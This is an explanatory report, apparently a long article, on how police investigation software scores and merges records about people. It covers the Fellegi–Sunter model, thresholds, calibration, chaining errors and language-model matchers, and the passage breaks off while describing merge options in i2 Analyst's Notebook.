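# Human review of machine-proposed links and merged records in police investigation software

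## What does it mean for police software to link or merge records?

Police forces often hold information about the same person in separate crime reports, custody records, intelligence notes and data from seized phones. Investigation software compares these records and may propose that two of them describe the same person, or that two people or two crimes are connected. An analyst may then confirm, reject or change the proposal. Some software joins the records without this review, which is meant to catch the software's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

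Computer scientists call the task of deciding which records describe the same thing entity resolution, and statisticians call it record linkage. An entity is a real person, object, place or event, and a record is one database entry about it. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) explains that a record lists attributes such as first name, last name, gender and date of birth. The task would hardly be needed if every record carried a reliable number unique to one person. Police records often lack one, and names are a poor substitute. In MEDLINE, a database of medical research, more than two thirds of authors shared a name with at least one other author. CREST's *From narratives to insight* also describes inconsistent recording and missing fields in police data, which it attributes to differences in systems, training and policy among 43 forces and to staff working under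 time pressure.

### Two records for Samuel Steele

In an invented example, one police force holds a record for Samuel Steele, born 14 March 1979, who is wanted on an outstanding warrant for missing court on a burglary charge. The neighbouring force holds a record for Samuel Steele, born 14 May 1997, who gave a witness statement about a car theft. Both records list the same mobile number. They may describe one man, since a clerk could have mistyped 1979 as 1997 and 03 as 05. They could also describe a father and son who share a phone. The Strategist's *Entity resolution* gives a similar example, in which a Bob Smith and a Robert E Smith use the same email address, and suggests settling the question with further details such as a home address or the type of device.

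Software could make three different proposals about Steele. It could propose a merge, which treats the two records as one person, so the witness to the car theft would have a warrant against him. It could propose a link, which keeps two men on file but connects them because they use the same phone, so the witness may know where the wanted man is. Or it could propose a crime linkage, a judgement from behaviour, place and time that the same offender committed two crimes. For example, the second force might have an unsolved burglary a few miles from the first one, at the same hour and with the same way in through a kitchen window. Linking the burglaries would not identify the offender. It would suggest that Steele committed the second only if he committed the first, and so far he has only been charged with that one.

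The shared phone is decent evidence for the link but weak evidence for the merge, and the two are easy to confuse. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) illustrates this mistake with made-up companies. An AI agent finds a speculative blog post about a partnership involving the Acme Cloud brand, takes it as proof that Acme AI, Inc. and Acme Cloud are the same firm, and carries the mistake over to a third company. The paper proposes holding back any irreversible merge until there is evidence about identity itself, because even good evidence that two companies are related doesn't show that they are the same company. Shared phone numbers can lead to the same error. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two food court tenants that share a number but are separate businesses.

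Analysts usually see linked records as a network chart, with a dot for each entity and a line for each connection. *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (Fischer, Hirsbrunner and colleagues, 2022) describes i2 Analyst's Notebook as one of the most common programs for drawing and studying such charts, and lists Nuix, DataWalk and Palantir Gotham as competitors gaining ground. Accepting a link adds one line to the chart. Accepting a merge removes a dot and moves all its lines to the dot that remains, so the merged Steele has the friends, addresses and cars of both the witness and the burglar. Many of these programs also calculate centrality, a measure of how well connected an entity is, and the merged Steele will tend to look more important than either man would separately because he has both men's acquaintances.

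A merge can also hide the reason for doubting it. Binette and Steorts use the term canonicalization for building one representative record from several that disagree. Some rule or person has to choose a date of birth for Steele, and if the finished record shows only 1979, the next officer to open it cannot see the conflict. Other systems leave the original records in place and link them with a shared identifier. Splink, a free program that the UK's Ministry of Justice built to connect records from courts, prisons and probation, works this way. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* calls each group of linked records a cluster.

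### False merges and missed merges

A false merge joins records that belong to different entities, while a missed merge leaves records of the same entity separate. For example, breast cancer appears under four names in four medical vocabularies. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) points out that a database which fails to join them treats them as four diseases, so a search for drugs connected with one misses those recorded under the other three. A false merge creates false connections, which spread through later searches and into any model trained on the data.

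If the two Steeles are one man and nobody joins the records, the second force took a statement from a wanted burglar and let him go. This harms the burglary victim and anyone he robs next. The error is also easy to miss. To save time, many programs compare only records that already agree on some field, such as year of birth, which Binette and Steorts mention as a typical choice. A program that grouped people by year of birth would never compare a record listing 1979 with one listing 1997, so no analyst would see the pair.

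Before Ian Huntley murdered two girls in Soham in 2002, British police forces had been unable to link or disclose the intelligence they held on him. Cambridgeshire police also made mistakes when vetting him for his job as a school caretaker. They entered his date of birth wrongly and searched the Police National Computer only under his alias, Ian Nixon, according to 4NI's *Police failures so serious other Huntleys may be out there*. Sir Michael Bichard, who led the public inquiry, found that these vetting errors "had only limited consequences" and that the wider problem was the failure to link and disclose intelligence. He recommended a national intelligence system, and the Police National Database went live in 2011. It combines data from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies, and users can search it by person, object and location, according to *Accuracy and equitability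 evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*.

Missed merges can also hurt the person on file. Binette and Steorts describe a law in the US state of Georgia that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. They report that about 670,000 registrations were cancelled in 2017 as a result. The equivalent in policing would be an arresting officer's search that misses the record containing a court order withdrawing Steele's warrant.

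A false merge harms someone who has usually done nothing wrong and does not know that the merge exists. If the Steeles are father and son, police may arrest the son on his father's warrant. Face matching has already led to similar arrests. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's facial recognition software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. *Who governs police AI?* (Storer, 2026) reports that the footage showed someone else of South Asian heritage. Face matching compares images rather than database records, but a false match, like a false merge, treats two people as one.

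False merges can spread, which makes them worse than a simple count of errors suggests. Imagine a third record, "S. Steele", with only a phone number. It contradicts neither of the other two, so a program may match it to both. If the program then assumes that two records matching the same third record also match each other, it merges all three into one man without anyone having compared the father with the son. Pavani and colleagues measured the effect of this chaining on public test data that contained no police records. They scored the results from 0 to 1, deducting for both wrong joins and missed ones. On a set of five million records, unrestricted chaining lowered the score from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values linked unrelated records into giant clusters. On a small set of bibliographic records, where the matcher made few false matches, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885. Whether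 chaining improves or ruins the results therefore depends on how good the individual matches are, and an analyst looking at one finished cluster cannot easily tell which has happened.

### Who decides

Software and analysts can share the decision in several ways. The software may only suggest a match, leaving the Steele records separate until a person joins them. It may instead merge them automatically, without anyone approving the merge or being told about it. A mixed arrangement falls between these two. The software merges records itself when their match score (its rating of how strong the possible match is) passes a confidence threshold, and sends weaker candidates to a person. Knogin's *Entity Resolution*, a vendor's documentation for a product that handles police databases among other sources, describes the mixed arrangement.

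The same program can work in more than one of these ways. The Ministry of Justice explains that matching with Splink is usually automatic, but in some uses it shows staff a list of possible matches and a person makes the final choice. Staff can also merge and unmerge records by hand. An outsider therefore can't learn much about who decides from knowing which product a force has bought. General assurances aren't much more informative. Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled* quotes a spokesperson who was asked about Nectar, a police pilot that runs on software from the American company Palantir. The spokesperson said that everything "is quality assured by an officer or staff member". That could equally mean that a person approves each merge before it takes effect or that someone reads over the output of merges already made.

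The mixed arrangement saves a great deal of work, but the analyst sees only the doubtful pairs. If the two Steeles shared an address as well as a phone, their score might clear the threshold, and the analyst would never see the error that most needed review.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Discussions of human review often fail to distinguish an analyst's trust in the software from their reliance on it and from its accuracy. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to believe that the software's proposals are sound. Reliance is what the analyst does, including whether they accept a proposal and how much they check it first. Accuracy is whether the result is correct, such as whether the two Steeles really are the same man.

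Analysts' opinions of the software, how they use it, and whether the merges they accept are right can all vary independently. An analyst who thinks the software is poor may still confirm every proposal if there are 200 to clear by five o'clock. Another may think highly of it and still check the custody photographs every time because the force's rules require it. A survey of analysts' opinions of a tool therefore cannot show how they use it, and a high acceptance rate cannot show that the accepted merges were right.

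Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), which summarises a study of AI across criminal justice in England and Wales, warns that people may stop checking a tool as it gets close to perfect, and so miss its rare errors. The study also found that the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to review the machine's output, often exists in name only. The full report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, by Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, draws on interviews with police, prosecutors, barristers, officials and people from technology firms. The interviews are good evidence of how people involved see human review, but they don't measure how many errors get through.

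Accuracy is hard to measure because often nobody knows the right answer. The Ministry of Justice had people label a sample of record pairs by hand to check Splink, but it does not treat their labels as the truth, because people cannot be sure whether two records match either, and the results varied with who did the labelling. In Steele's case, someone could find out by asking him.

### Leads and evidence

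How much a wrong merge matters depends on what the police do with it. A lead is information that justifies looking further. Evidence is material that one side puts before a court to prove a fact, and that the other side can challenge. The shared phone number is a lead. An officer might follow it up by comparing the witness with the custody photograph from the burglary arrest, or by checking his fingerprints, which could serve as evidence of who he is.

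Police in England and Wales need reasonable grounds for suspicion to arrest someone, which is far short of proof, so they can hold a person in a cell on a lead that has not met the tests a court would apply. Under the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, there should be "human intervention" before facial recognition leads to any decision that affects a person. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told Storer that almost any officer can get the basic training needed to sign off a match. Thames Valley has about 40 officers trained in recognising faces, but by Neville's account none of them looked at the Choudhury match before the arrest.

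Agencies also use links that no court will examine. In a pilot in Essex, the Ministry of Justice uses Splink to find the Police National Computer numbers of people on probation, and police receive those numbers daily to check for new arrests. If Splink found the wrong number for someone, their probation officer could hear about another person's arrest.

### How far police forces have adopted the software

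The idea dates back to at least 2009, when Route Fifty's *Entity resolution helps FBI's N-Dex system connect the dots* described an American system for sharing records between police agencies. The system could show that a witness in one county had been a suspect in another, which is almost exactly Steele's case. Ambitions in Britain have since grown. The Northumbria University study mapped 70 AI tools in criminal justice in June 2026, of which 27 were live and about 34 on trial. Most do jobs other than linking records, such as transcription. The closest category to linking in Statewatch's *Growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* contains 19 tools that can combine inputs "to enrich or predict", but that figure is only a rough guide to how many join records.

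Palantir has a large and disputed role in this work. According to the Good Law Project, a campaign group, Palantir's UK chief said in 2025 that the company worked with almost a dozen British forces, but many forces will not confirm it. That year the East Midlands Special Operations Unit (EMSOU) hired Palantir for a pilot using Home Office money, according to its *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025). In May 2026 the mayor of London blocked a £50m contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. In September, Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* that five East Midlands forces were pulling out of their pilot.

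National plans are moving the other way. In NPCC's *Bridging the gap between force data* (2026), police chiefs set out a National Data Integration and Exploitation Service that would let officers reach records held by other forces. They say they do not want a single national platform, though the director of the office in charge speaks of "a single version of the truth". Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) predicts that a huge increase in data sharing will follow, and Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans* puts the number of law enforcement agencies contributing data at more than 50. As forces share more records, there will be more pairs like the two Steeles.

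For now, each chief officer decides which AI tools their force uses. The government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) promises a public registry that will explain what each tool does, its risks and how the force reduces them. Exemptions were still under discussion when the factsheet came out in June.

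## How does software score a possible match, and where do thresholds come from?

Matching programs usually work in six steps. They clean the records, choose pairs to compare, compare each pair field by field, turn the results into a match score, decide what to do with the pair, and group the joined records into clusters. They apply the confidence threshold in the fifth step, but the earlier steps determine which pairs reach it and what scores those pairs have.

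Cleaning removes meaningless differences between records. A program might put every name in capitals, strip out hyphens and rewrite phone numbers in one format, so that a number beginning 07 matches the same number beginning +44. Cleaning won't catch the error if a clerk typed 1997 instead of 1979, because 1997 is a valid year.

Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, so most programs compare only records that already share some feature, a shortcut called blocking. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) ran Splink on a public set of 50,000 records about people. Blocking cut the possible pairs from about 1.25 billion to roughly 478,000. One rule kept any two records that shared the first three letters of the forename and the first four of the surname, so it would keep the witness and the burglar called Samuel Steele as a pair.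 Another required the same surname and date of birth.

The program then notes for each field whether the two values agree, partly agree or disagree, or whether one is missing. For names, it usually measures how similar the spellings are, which works well for typing errors but badly for nicknames. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that "Robert" and "Roberta", almost certainly two people, score 0.97 out of 1, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Someone also has to decide how similar two names must be to count as agreeing. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which simulated a census built from population registers, set its cut-offs for names at 0.9 and 0.7. With those cut-offs, "Robert" and "Roberta" count as a close match, and "Robert" and "Bob" as a disagreement.

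### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Much of today's scoring derives from *A Theory for Record Linkage*, a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. The paper gives each field two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. m is less than 1 because clerks mistype and people move house or marry. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

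Dividing m by u shows how strongly an agreement favours a match. If surnames agree in 95% of true matches and in 1% of non-matches, agreement is 95 times as likely among the true matches. A disagreement has its own ratio, (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1 and counts against the match. Fellegi and Sunter took the logarithm of each ratio so that a program could add the results instead of multiplying them:

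- if the field agrees, its weight is log(m/u);
- if it disagrees, its weight is log((1 − m)/(1 − u));
- if it is missing from either record, its weight is zero.

The match score is the sum of these weights. A rare surname gets a higher weight than a common one because strangers seldom share it.

Finding u is fairly easy, because nearly all pairs in a large database are non-matches and a program can count how often they agree. Finding m is harder, since it seems to require a supply of known matches. Fellegi and Sunter offered two alternatives. One used outside knowledge of how common each name was and how often clerks got it wrong. The other inferred m from the patterns of agreement in the files themselves. Lam and colleagues used a modern relative of the second method, called expectation maximisation, which needs no labelled pairs but leaves its results unchecked. The program starts with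 rough values for m and u and uses them to estimate how likely each pair is to match. It then recalculates m and u from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

The model needs two thresholds. The program joins pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one. Pairs in between, which Fellegi and Sunter called "possible links", fall in the review band and go to a clerk. According to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, the model still generally outperforms other methods in comparisons. Splink, which Germany's statistics office uses, is based on a version of the model.

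### A search through a million records

Suppose police arrest a man who gives his name as Samuel Steele, born 14 March 1979, and a program searches a million records for him. Exactly one record is his, the one with the burglary warrant, and it agrees with the arrest record on first name, surname and date of birth. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The u for date of birth assumes that birth dates are spread evenly over about 55 years, or 20,000 days.

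| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight (log to base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.6 |
| Forename | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 1/20,000 | 19,000 | 14.2 |
| All three | | | 81,225,000 | 26.3 |

Before the program compares anything, the odds that a given record is Steele's are only about one to a million. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of 81 million gives odds of about 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988.

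Counting the records gives the same answer. Among the million records of other people, about 10,000 have the surname Steele, and about 200 of those are also called Samuel. Each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of having the same date of birth as the person being searched for, so the search should turn up, on average, 0.01 wrong records that agree on everything. The right record agrees on everything about 81% of the time, and dividing 0.81 by 0.01 gives 81.

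Now suppose the man is called Samuel Jones, in a district where one person in twenty is a Jones. The surname's u rises to 0.05 and its ratio drops from 95 to 19. The odds fall to about 16 to 1 and the probability to 0.942, although the two Jones records agree just as closely as the two Steele records. About one such match in seventeen would be wrong, compared with one in 82 for Steele.

### What the 1969 proof guarantees

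An agency using Fellegi and Sunter's rule first chooses how often it will tolerate joining records of different people and how often it will tolerate rejecting a match between records of the same person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for those two error rates, no other rule using the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs for clerks to review. This mattered to them because manual checking was expensive. If the review band was large, they wrote, "the linkage process is of doubtful utility". They also noted that an agency willing to accept more errors could eliminate the band, leaving clerks no pairs to review.

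An arresting officer would want to know what share of the merges will be right, but the proof doesn't establish that. The first of the two error rates is a share of all the non-matching pairs, and there are a great many. If a force allows the program to join one non-matching pair in 100,000, a search through a million records can produce ten false matches alongside the one true match and still be within the limit. Fellegi and Sunter explained that the prior odds of a match do not enter their theorem for this reason, and that the result would change for anyone trying to minimise the overall chance of error or the total cost.

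The guarantee also depends on correct values of m and u. It covers only the program's decisions, not those of the clerks who judge pairs in the review band, and it does not fully account for the effects of blocking. The program in effect rejects any pair it never compares, so blocking reduces false merges but increases missed matches.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

An agency can instead start from the harm that each mistake does. Let p be the probability that two records belong to the same person. If the program merges them, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false merge. If it leaves them apart, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Merging is the cheaper choice when

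(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If the force decides that a false merge is 50 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 50/51, or 0.980. The software merges the Steele records, at 0.988, automatically. The Jones records, at 0.942, fall below the threshold and go to a person.

The threshold depends on the ratio, set here at 50. Data can't determine that number, because someone has to judge how many wanted men may be missed for each innocent man arrested. At a ratio of 10, the threshold falls to 0.909 and the software merges the Jones records without review. At 1,000, it rises to 0.999 and even the Steele records need a reviewer. The right ratio also depends on how the merged record is used. A wrong merge that sends officers to someone's door is worse than one that puts an extra row in a crime analyst's spreadsheet, so a force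 that uses a single threshold for both jobs will have the wrong one for at least one of them.

The formula compares merging the records with leaving them apart, but it omits a third choice, review, which has its own cost. Suppose a person can check a pair for a tenth of the cost of a missed merge and never gets it wrong. Review is then the best choice for every pair with a match probability between 0.1 and 0.998, which includes the Steele records. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows that range, but competent, low-cost review still justifies checking a much wider range of pairs than the simple formula suggests. In *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001) aimed to minimise cost, and contrasted this with the older aim of sending as few cases as possible to clerks.

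Thresholds for showing a pair to a person can be very low. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists and similar registers from 45 jurisdictions, which banks use to check their customers. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested its rule-based matcher at a threshold of 0.15 in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. The matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but about one in six of the pairs it flagged was wrong. That tradeoff is reasonable when an analyst checks each flagged pair, but the threshold would be far too low for automatic merging.

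### Relatives and shared addresses

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that when two records belong to different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Families often break this assumption because relatives share surnames, addresses and landlines, and some fathers give sons their own first name.

This can go badly wrong, as it does with the original two Steeles, who are father and son. The warrant record and the witness record agree on both names but disagree on date of birth. With the probabilities in the table, and one true match in a million, the chance that they are the same man is about 1 in 4,700. But the records also share a mobile number. If two records of the same man show the same phone half the time, and two records of different people do so once in a million, the phone's ratio is 500,000. That raises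 the odds of a match to 107 to 1, a probability of 0.991, and the program merges the two men's records.

The mistake is using one in a million as the chance that two different men share a phone. That figure is fair for strangers, but the program is comparing men with the same full name, and some such pairs are father and son. If one such pair in a thousand shares a phone, the same evidence gives a ratio of only 500, and the probability drops to about 0.10.

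Fellegi and Sunter warned that when fields depend on each other, the weights can no longer be read as probabilities. They believed that sorting record pairs into links and non-links would still work well if the records contained enough identifying information. That is plausible for a census with full names, birth dates and addresses, but police intelligence often contains less, and many of the people in it know each other. Fellegi and Sunter's model can account for dependence between fields by treating several related details as one combined field. A program could score "same surname, same address and same phone" as a single pattern and estimate how often it occurs between records of different people.

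Shared acquaintances can also cause false matches. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, asked two of Anthropic's Claude models whether pairs of similar author names belonged to one person. Both models confidently merged Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, two different people with overlapping co-authors. Police software could make the same mistake with two brothers in the same gang, who would also have overlapping associates.

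### Chaining

Scores apply to pairs of records, but an analyst wants to open one file per person, so the program has to group the pairs into clusters. The simplest method, called transitive closure, is the chaining that merged the father and son through the record for "S. Steele". It assumes that if A is B and B is C, then A must be C. That is true of identity, but the program has only probable matches, so the conclusion can be wrong.

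Ten records form 45 pairs, but a program can join them into one cluster with nine matches, each linking one record to the next. It may have scored and rejected some of the other 36 pairs. If each of the nine matches has a 0.98 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.83. The cluster can therefore have about a one in six chance of including another person's record, even though every match met the threshold.

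A stricter program can compare each new record with one representative of the cluster, which prevents long chains but leaves more records of the same person apart. It can also require every pair in the cluster to pass. The problem gets harder with more databases. Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg observed in *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage* that the usual practice with three or more lists was to link them two at a time and then reconcile the contradictions ad hoc. A person who reviews pairs one by one may never learn how the program reconciled them.

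### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if p really is the probability that a pair matches. A matcher is calibrated if, at every score, the share of true matches agrees with the score, so that about 90% of the pairs it scores at about 0.9 are true matches. Many scores aren't calibrated. Users are unlikely to mistake i2's score, which runs from 1 to 9, for a probability, but they could more easily make that mistake with a score between 0 and 1. The British government guidance *Quality assessment in data linkage* describes the match weight as "essentially a score" that ranks the possible patterns of agreement, and a ranking can be excellent even when the numbers attached to it are far too high. Lam and colleagues used Splink's match probabilities to rank pairs and divide them into ten bands, and expressly did not assume that the probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

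Pakistan's list of proscribed persons contains two men called Khalid Mehmood. They have different fathers and national identity numbers, and addresses in different cities. Smith and colleagues found that the OpenSanctions matcher scored the pair 0.98, almost exactly the threshold derived above for automatic merging. The score was high because the names were identical and the program gave too little weight to the fields that disagreed. It did not mean that only one such pair in fifty is wrong, as a probability of 0.98 would.

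Even a calibrated score can go out of date. The arrested Steele's score of 0.988 assumed a search through a million records. If his force gains access to its neighbours' databases and searches ten million, ten times as many strangers can match by coincidence. The odds fall to about 8 to 1 and the probability to 0.89, so the records no longer qualify for automatic merging. A program that still reports 0.988 now overstates the probability. *FlexRL* (2026), which describes a free record linkage program, says calibration is affected by the number of people in the population, the overlap between the sources, missing values, mistakes and details that change over time. It also explains that if the scores are calibrated, subtracting the average score of the merged pairs from 1 gives the expected share of false merges. An average of 0.99 would then imply that about one merge in a hundred is wrong.

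The alternative is to check a sample by hand, but a small sample gives a very imprecise estimate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combined records of air accidents from many countries, found one false merge among the 59 merges that the checker could settle. That is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 9.1%. A police force that wanted to keep false merges below 2% couldn't tell from such a sample whether it had succeeded. Larger samples take more staff time. When Lam and colleagues cut the share of pairs sampled for review from about 23% to about 7%, the error in their estimate of the overall match rate roughly doubled. Their estimates for individual score bands worsened most in the middle, where matches and non-matches are most mixed.

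### Language models as matchers

A language model can read two records as text and decide whether they match, without anyone setting m and u. It can match a nickname such as Bob to Robert, or two spellings of the same Arabic name. Smith and colleagues collected 755,540 pairs from OpenSanctions and tested several models on samples of them. They reported F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. The rule-based matcher scored 91.3% and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0%.

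The gap is real, but both figures overstate how well the matchers perform. A third of the pairs were side effects of other merges, such as two entries for one politician's job, and all of these were true matches. Answering "same" every time would have scored 87.0%. The models sometimes took a small error, such as a date one day out, as proof that two records described different people. This matters for police records because a mistyped birth date looks like the kind of contradiction the prompt had told the models to look for.

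On simpler data, older methods perform about as well as language models. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a language model with a rule that measured how many words two product descriptions shared. The rule scored an F1 of 0.950. Of 2,194 pairs, only the rule was right on 67 and only the model was right on 64. Dasanaike found a similar result when matching records of people. A method built on language models did about as well as Splink on clean administrative records, and its advantage was on records that Splink missed.

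A threshold on a language model's confidence is reliable only if that confidence reflects how often pairs really match. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, to match products, citations, songs and companies. They grouped its answers into bands by confidence and compared the confidence in each band with the share of pairs that really matched. The average gap was small, from about 0.004 to 0.055 depending on the data, but the worst band in the product data had a gap of 0.93, which made the model's confidence there nearly the opposite of the truth. The model put almost all its scores close to 0 or 1, and the worst gaps came in bands with few pairs. The range of scores sent for human review would normally fall in the sparse middle, so the average gap is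 a poor guide to how reliable those scores are. A standard correction, which pulls every score towards the middle by the same factor, cut the average gap by up to 24% but mostly made no significant difference to the worst gap.

Newer models have a different weakness. They wrongly accept more records as a cluster grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, gave models some records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it, changing only how many of the company's records the model could see. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from other companies with similar names when it saw one record, and 24.5% when it saw sixteen. The rise was 22 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and between 13.5 and 32.3 for six open models. The models also recognised many more true matches, 71% instead of 11% for Sonnet 5, but for most models,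 seeing more records had much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

In tests by Han and colleagues, one false merge made further false merges more likely. They took a group of four correct records and replaced one with a record of the wrong company. For one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, the chance of accepting another record from that wrong company rose from 31% to 55%. In an online test with larger clusters, 83% of the same model's wrong decisions had a stated probability of at least 0.9999, so a threshold on stated probability couldn't separate them from the right ones. The increase in false merges disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian data in which a single record, with its full address, was enough to identify the company. Setting one threshold on labelled examples let five of the six open models find more true matches with no detectable loss of accuracy.

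That experiment did not test records of people. If the effect carries over to them, the person most at risk of a wrong match is someone whose name resembles a prolific offender's. The offender's file holds dozens of records with little detail. Each new record would need less evidence to join, and one wrong arrest report in the file would make another more likely.

Asking a second model doesn't resolve many borderline pairs. The two Claude models in *Beyond coauthorship* gave the same answer on only 42% of 372 such pairs, and that answer was often "unsure". Both labeled seven pairs as the same person with high confidence, including the two Kims.

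### Links from reports, chats and case files

A proposed link between two people needs a different kind of score from a proposed merge, because it doesn't require evidence that they are the same person. The simplest score uses co-occurrence, which means that two names appear in the same report, chat or phone record. A program counts the shared appearances and may compare them with the number expected by chance. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 reports, of which 20 mention Steele and 50 mention a dealer in stolen goods. If the names were scattered at random, they would appear together in an average of 0.1 reports. If they appear together in three, that is 30 times the number expected by chance. A custody sergeant named in 2,000 reports would share four with Steele by chance, so a program that ranks links by raw count would put the sergeant above the dealer.

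Co-occurrence also doesn't show how people are connected. Steele, for example, appears in the same report as the woman he allegedly burgled. The problem is worse in large groups, because a chat with 30 members contains 435 pairs of people, and most of those pairs may never have communicated directly.

In *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data*, Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues (2024) built this kind of link from phones seized in two Italian investigations, one into fraud and one into corruption. The corruption case contained 1,442 chats and 364,690 messages. Their software transcribed voice messages, picked out the names of people, organisations and places, matched the personal names to known participants where it could, and recorded each name as "mentioned in" a chat. A typical keyword supplied by investigators returned chats that mentioned 568 different entities.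 The researchers used these entities as filters to narrow a search rather than treating them all as connected, which would be useless.

The system's name recognition was poor. When the researchers tested it on six chats they had annotated by hand, only 44.0% of the names it marked were exactly right, and it found only 21.4% of the names present. Counting partial overlaps raised these figures to 71.4% and 35.1%. People in chats abbreviate names and ignore capital letters, and the recogniser had been trained on Italian legal text. Current large models would probably do better. But the software can't chart a link if it missed one of the names, so the absence of a link between two suspects in such a system is weak evidence that they are unconnected.

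Language models can also extract relationships from a case file. *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) applied Llama 3.3, an open model, to 16 American court opinions about human smuggling. The software first lists every name and description in the text, such as "the driver" or "the agents". It then builds a table that maps each description to a named person, and replaces the descriptions in the document with those names. This is difficult because "the driver" may be a smuggler in one sentence and a border patrol officer in the next. Finally, the model extracts people, places, vehicles and routes, lists the connections between them, and gives each connection a strength score based on the wording.

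Such charts usually go wrong by showing one person as several dots. With Meher and colleagues' method, duplicates made up 10.61% of the entities in short opinions and 17.78% in long ones, compared with 27.02% and 36.01% for GraphRAG, a general-purpose tool. Averaged over two rival methods and both lengths, their method reduced duplication by 45.21%.

The evaluation counted duplicates, which are missed merges, but did not count false merges. A program that merged every person in the file into a single dot would have no duplicates. The last stage of LINK-KG merges any two entities of the same type with exactly the same name, so it would combine a father and son both called Samuel Steele unless an earlier stage had told them apart. The researchers also measured how many irrelevant entities, such as courts, cluttered the charts, but they did not test whether the connections were true or whether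 better-supported connections had stronger scores.

A link's strength score would be harder to test than a merge score. Two records either belong to one person or they don't, so it is possible in principle to check whether 98% of the merges scored 0.98 are correct. But "connected" could mean that two men are brothers, that they share a cell, or that one owes the other money. A link strength of 0.98 can't be calibrated until someone specifies which relationship the proposed link refers to.

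## What can an analyst do with a proposed merge or link?

An analyst who sees a proposal to merge the two Steeles may want to do something other than accept or reject it, such as wait for a custody photograph, remove one doubtful record from an otherwise good set, or make the program give less weight to a shared phone. Their options depend on the product. Most public information about those options comes from the makers' manuals, which describe how the software should work but not how police forces have set it up or how often analysts use each function.

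### Merging, linking and excluding in i2 Analyst's Notebook

Analyst's Notebook searches a chart for duplicates at the analyst's request. i2 Group's *Finding and resolving matching entities* lists several kinds of search. Label matching compares only the names and identities on the chart, and can ignore differences in capitalization. Smart matching compares many more details and scores each pair from 1 (weak match) to 9 (strong match).

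The program first checks that two entities have comparable types, so it will not match a person with an organisation. According to i2 Group's *Smart matching*, it then allows for typing errors such as "Micheal", nicknames such as Dick for Richard, and names that sound alike. A car's number plate counts for more than its colour. Contradictions lower the score, such as the different titles in "Mr D Kent" and "Mrs D Kent".

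The program compares people by name, title, gender, date of birth, job title and email address. It ignores any other property an analyst has entered for a person, which could include a phone number or home address. Ignoring a phone number would help with the father and son, whose shared phone can push a match score far too high. It would also make it harder to match a wanted man who gives a false name but keeps his phone. The program also examines the links between entities, so a phone drawn as a separate dot may affect the score, but the manual does not explain how.

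The analyst chooses the threshold. i2 Group suggests starting at 9 to find the strongest matches, then repeating the search at lower settings. Its example is a chart with five entities called Sam Steele (not the father and son mentioned earlier), each capitalized differently. Two have the attribute "Male" and three "Female". At a threshold of 1, the program returns all five as one set. At 6, it returns the three women and the two men as separate sets. An analyst who merged the whole set at the lower setting would combine at least two people. But the program merges nothing until the analyst acts, so the cost rule for automatic merging does not apply.

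The program draws each set as a small chart, with a line between possible duplicates. According to i2 Group's *Resolve matched entities*, double-clicking a line opens a card listing the properties the program compared. Symbols show whether each property raised the score, lowered it, made no difference or contained a contradiction, such as "Mr Alison Smith". For the father and son, the card would presumably show a plus beside the names and a minus beside the dates of birth, which is more useful than a score of 5 alone.

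The analyst can then do one of three things:

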